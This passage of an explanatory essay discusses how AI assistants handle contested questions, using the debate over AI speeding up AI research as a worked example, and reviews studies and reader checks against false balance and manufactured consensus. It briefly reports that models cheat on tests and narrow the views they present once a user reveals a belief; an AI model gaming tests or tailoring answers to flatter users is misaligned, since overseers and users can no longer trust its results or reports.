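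> Both sides of this debate accept that AI already speeds up AI research. They disagree about whether the effect will become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon, though two of them call the underlying numbers "very loose". Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, which would weaken the feedback. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects a sudden jump like the recent one in mathematics. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen, but people also use that term for weaker kinds of feedback.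 No poll of alignment researchers on this question seems to exist, so nobody knows how their opinion divides. The people named here have all published their views, and some have a stake in the subject. In a 2023 survey, most of the AI researchers who answered gave a related argument at least about an even chance of being right, but the question assumed that AI already did nearly all research. Much depends on whether progress hits a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments or the need for people to judge which ideas to pursue. The most useful evidence would show how much faster research goes when models improve and computing power stays the same. The evaluator METR saw no serious bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic withheld part of the analysis.

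An answer can avoid both failures by stating in its first paragraph what the two sides agree on and what they dispute. It names people instead of writing "some researchers", so readers can look up what they wrote. If only one survey is available, the answer states whose opinions were counted and why the survey doesn't settle the matter. It gives no estimated percentage when there is no survey.

This answer has weaknesses. It covers only people who have published their views, and they may be more certain than their colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues come first, which could make their position look like the default. Other knowledgeable people might choose a different set of five views. The answer is also more than 250 words, and many people won't read that much.

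The same format would be a mistake for a settled question. If the researcher had asked whether models ever cheat on tests, a good answer would say yes and mention that METR and OpenAI have both reported it. It would need nothing more, though it could add that the implications are disputed.

### What tests of these remedies have found

There is very little evidence on whether any of these remedies works in an assistant. In Liu and colleagues' study, general instructions to be balanced hardly changed how often models made claims that some of their sources contradicted. Stray and colleagues' experiment is the largest relevant test, but it covered only value questions. Participants praised the balanced answers more often than the models' usual answers for their neutral tone, but less often for being clear and concise.

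The experiment also suggests that readers are poor judges of whether an answer is one-sided. Participants rated each answer on approval, bias, fairness, how well it summarised the issue, and whether it included their view. These ratings correlated strongly, so Stray and colleagues treat them all as measures of ideologically motivated approval. Participants considered an answer that argued for their own side about as fair as the balanced answer, with a difference of at most 2% on average.

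If readers who agree with an answer don't notice that it leaves out the other side, a test can't rely on asking them whether the answer was fair. It's safer to ask them for something testers can check, such as an estimate of how experts divide on the question. Apparently nobody has yet tested whether an instruction that varies with how settled the question is reduces both false balance and manufactured consensus at once.

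### Checks a researcher can make

A researcher can check an answer herself when a lot depends on it. She should ask the question before telling the assistant what she thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the separate claims people made in real discussions, and finds that models cover a narrower range of views once a user reveals a belief. If she has already argued for one side, she can start a new conversation.

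A reader's most useful follow-up is probably to ask for the strongest paper on the other side and then read the paper itself, because models often broaden a paper's conclusions when they summarize it. If the paper is careful and the first answer never mentioned it, that answer may have manufactured a consensus. But an assistant will usually find some dissent if asked, so the existence of a dissenting paper proves very little. If the strongest objection rests on a tiny study or an obvious error, the question may be more settled than the first answer suggested. It also helps to read the best reply to the paper, since a specialist may have found a flaw that the reader would miss.

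When an answer includes a phrase like "most researchers", a reader can ask for the source of the count. If the assistant names a survey, the reader should check who took part, when, and exactly what they were asked, since wording alone moved the AI Impacts forecast by decades. If there is no survey, the reader should treat "most" as a guess.

A second assistant is useful if it disagrees with the first, but agreement between them is weak evidence because models tend to produce the same arguments. A better check is to send the summary to someone who holds the minority view and ask what it gets wrong. This is a simple version of the ideological Turing test, and that person can also point out a missing argument that neither the researcher nor the assistant knew to look for.

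Together, these checks could take an afternoon or more, so she should save them for the claims that could change her choice of plan. An afternoon of checking is worthwhile if the wrong plan would waste 50 weeks of her work.
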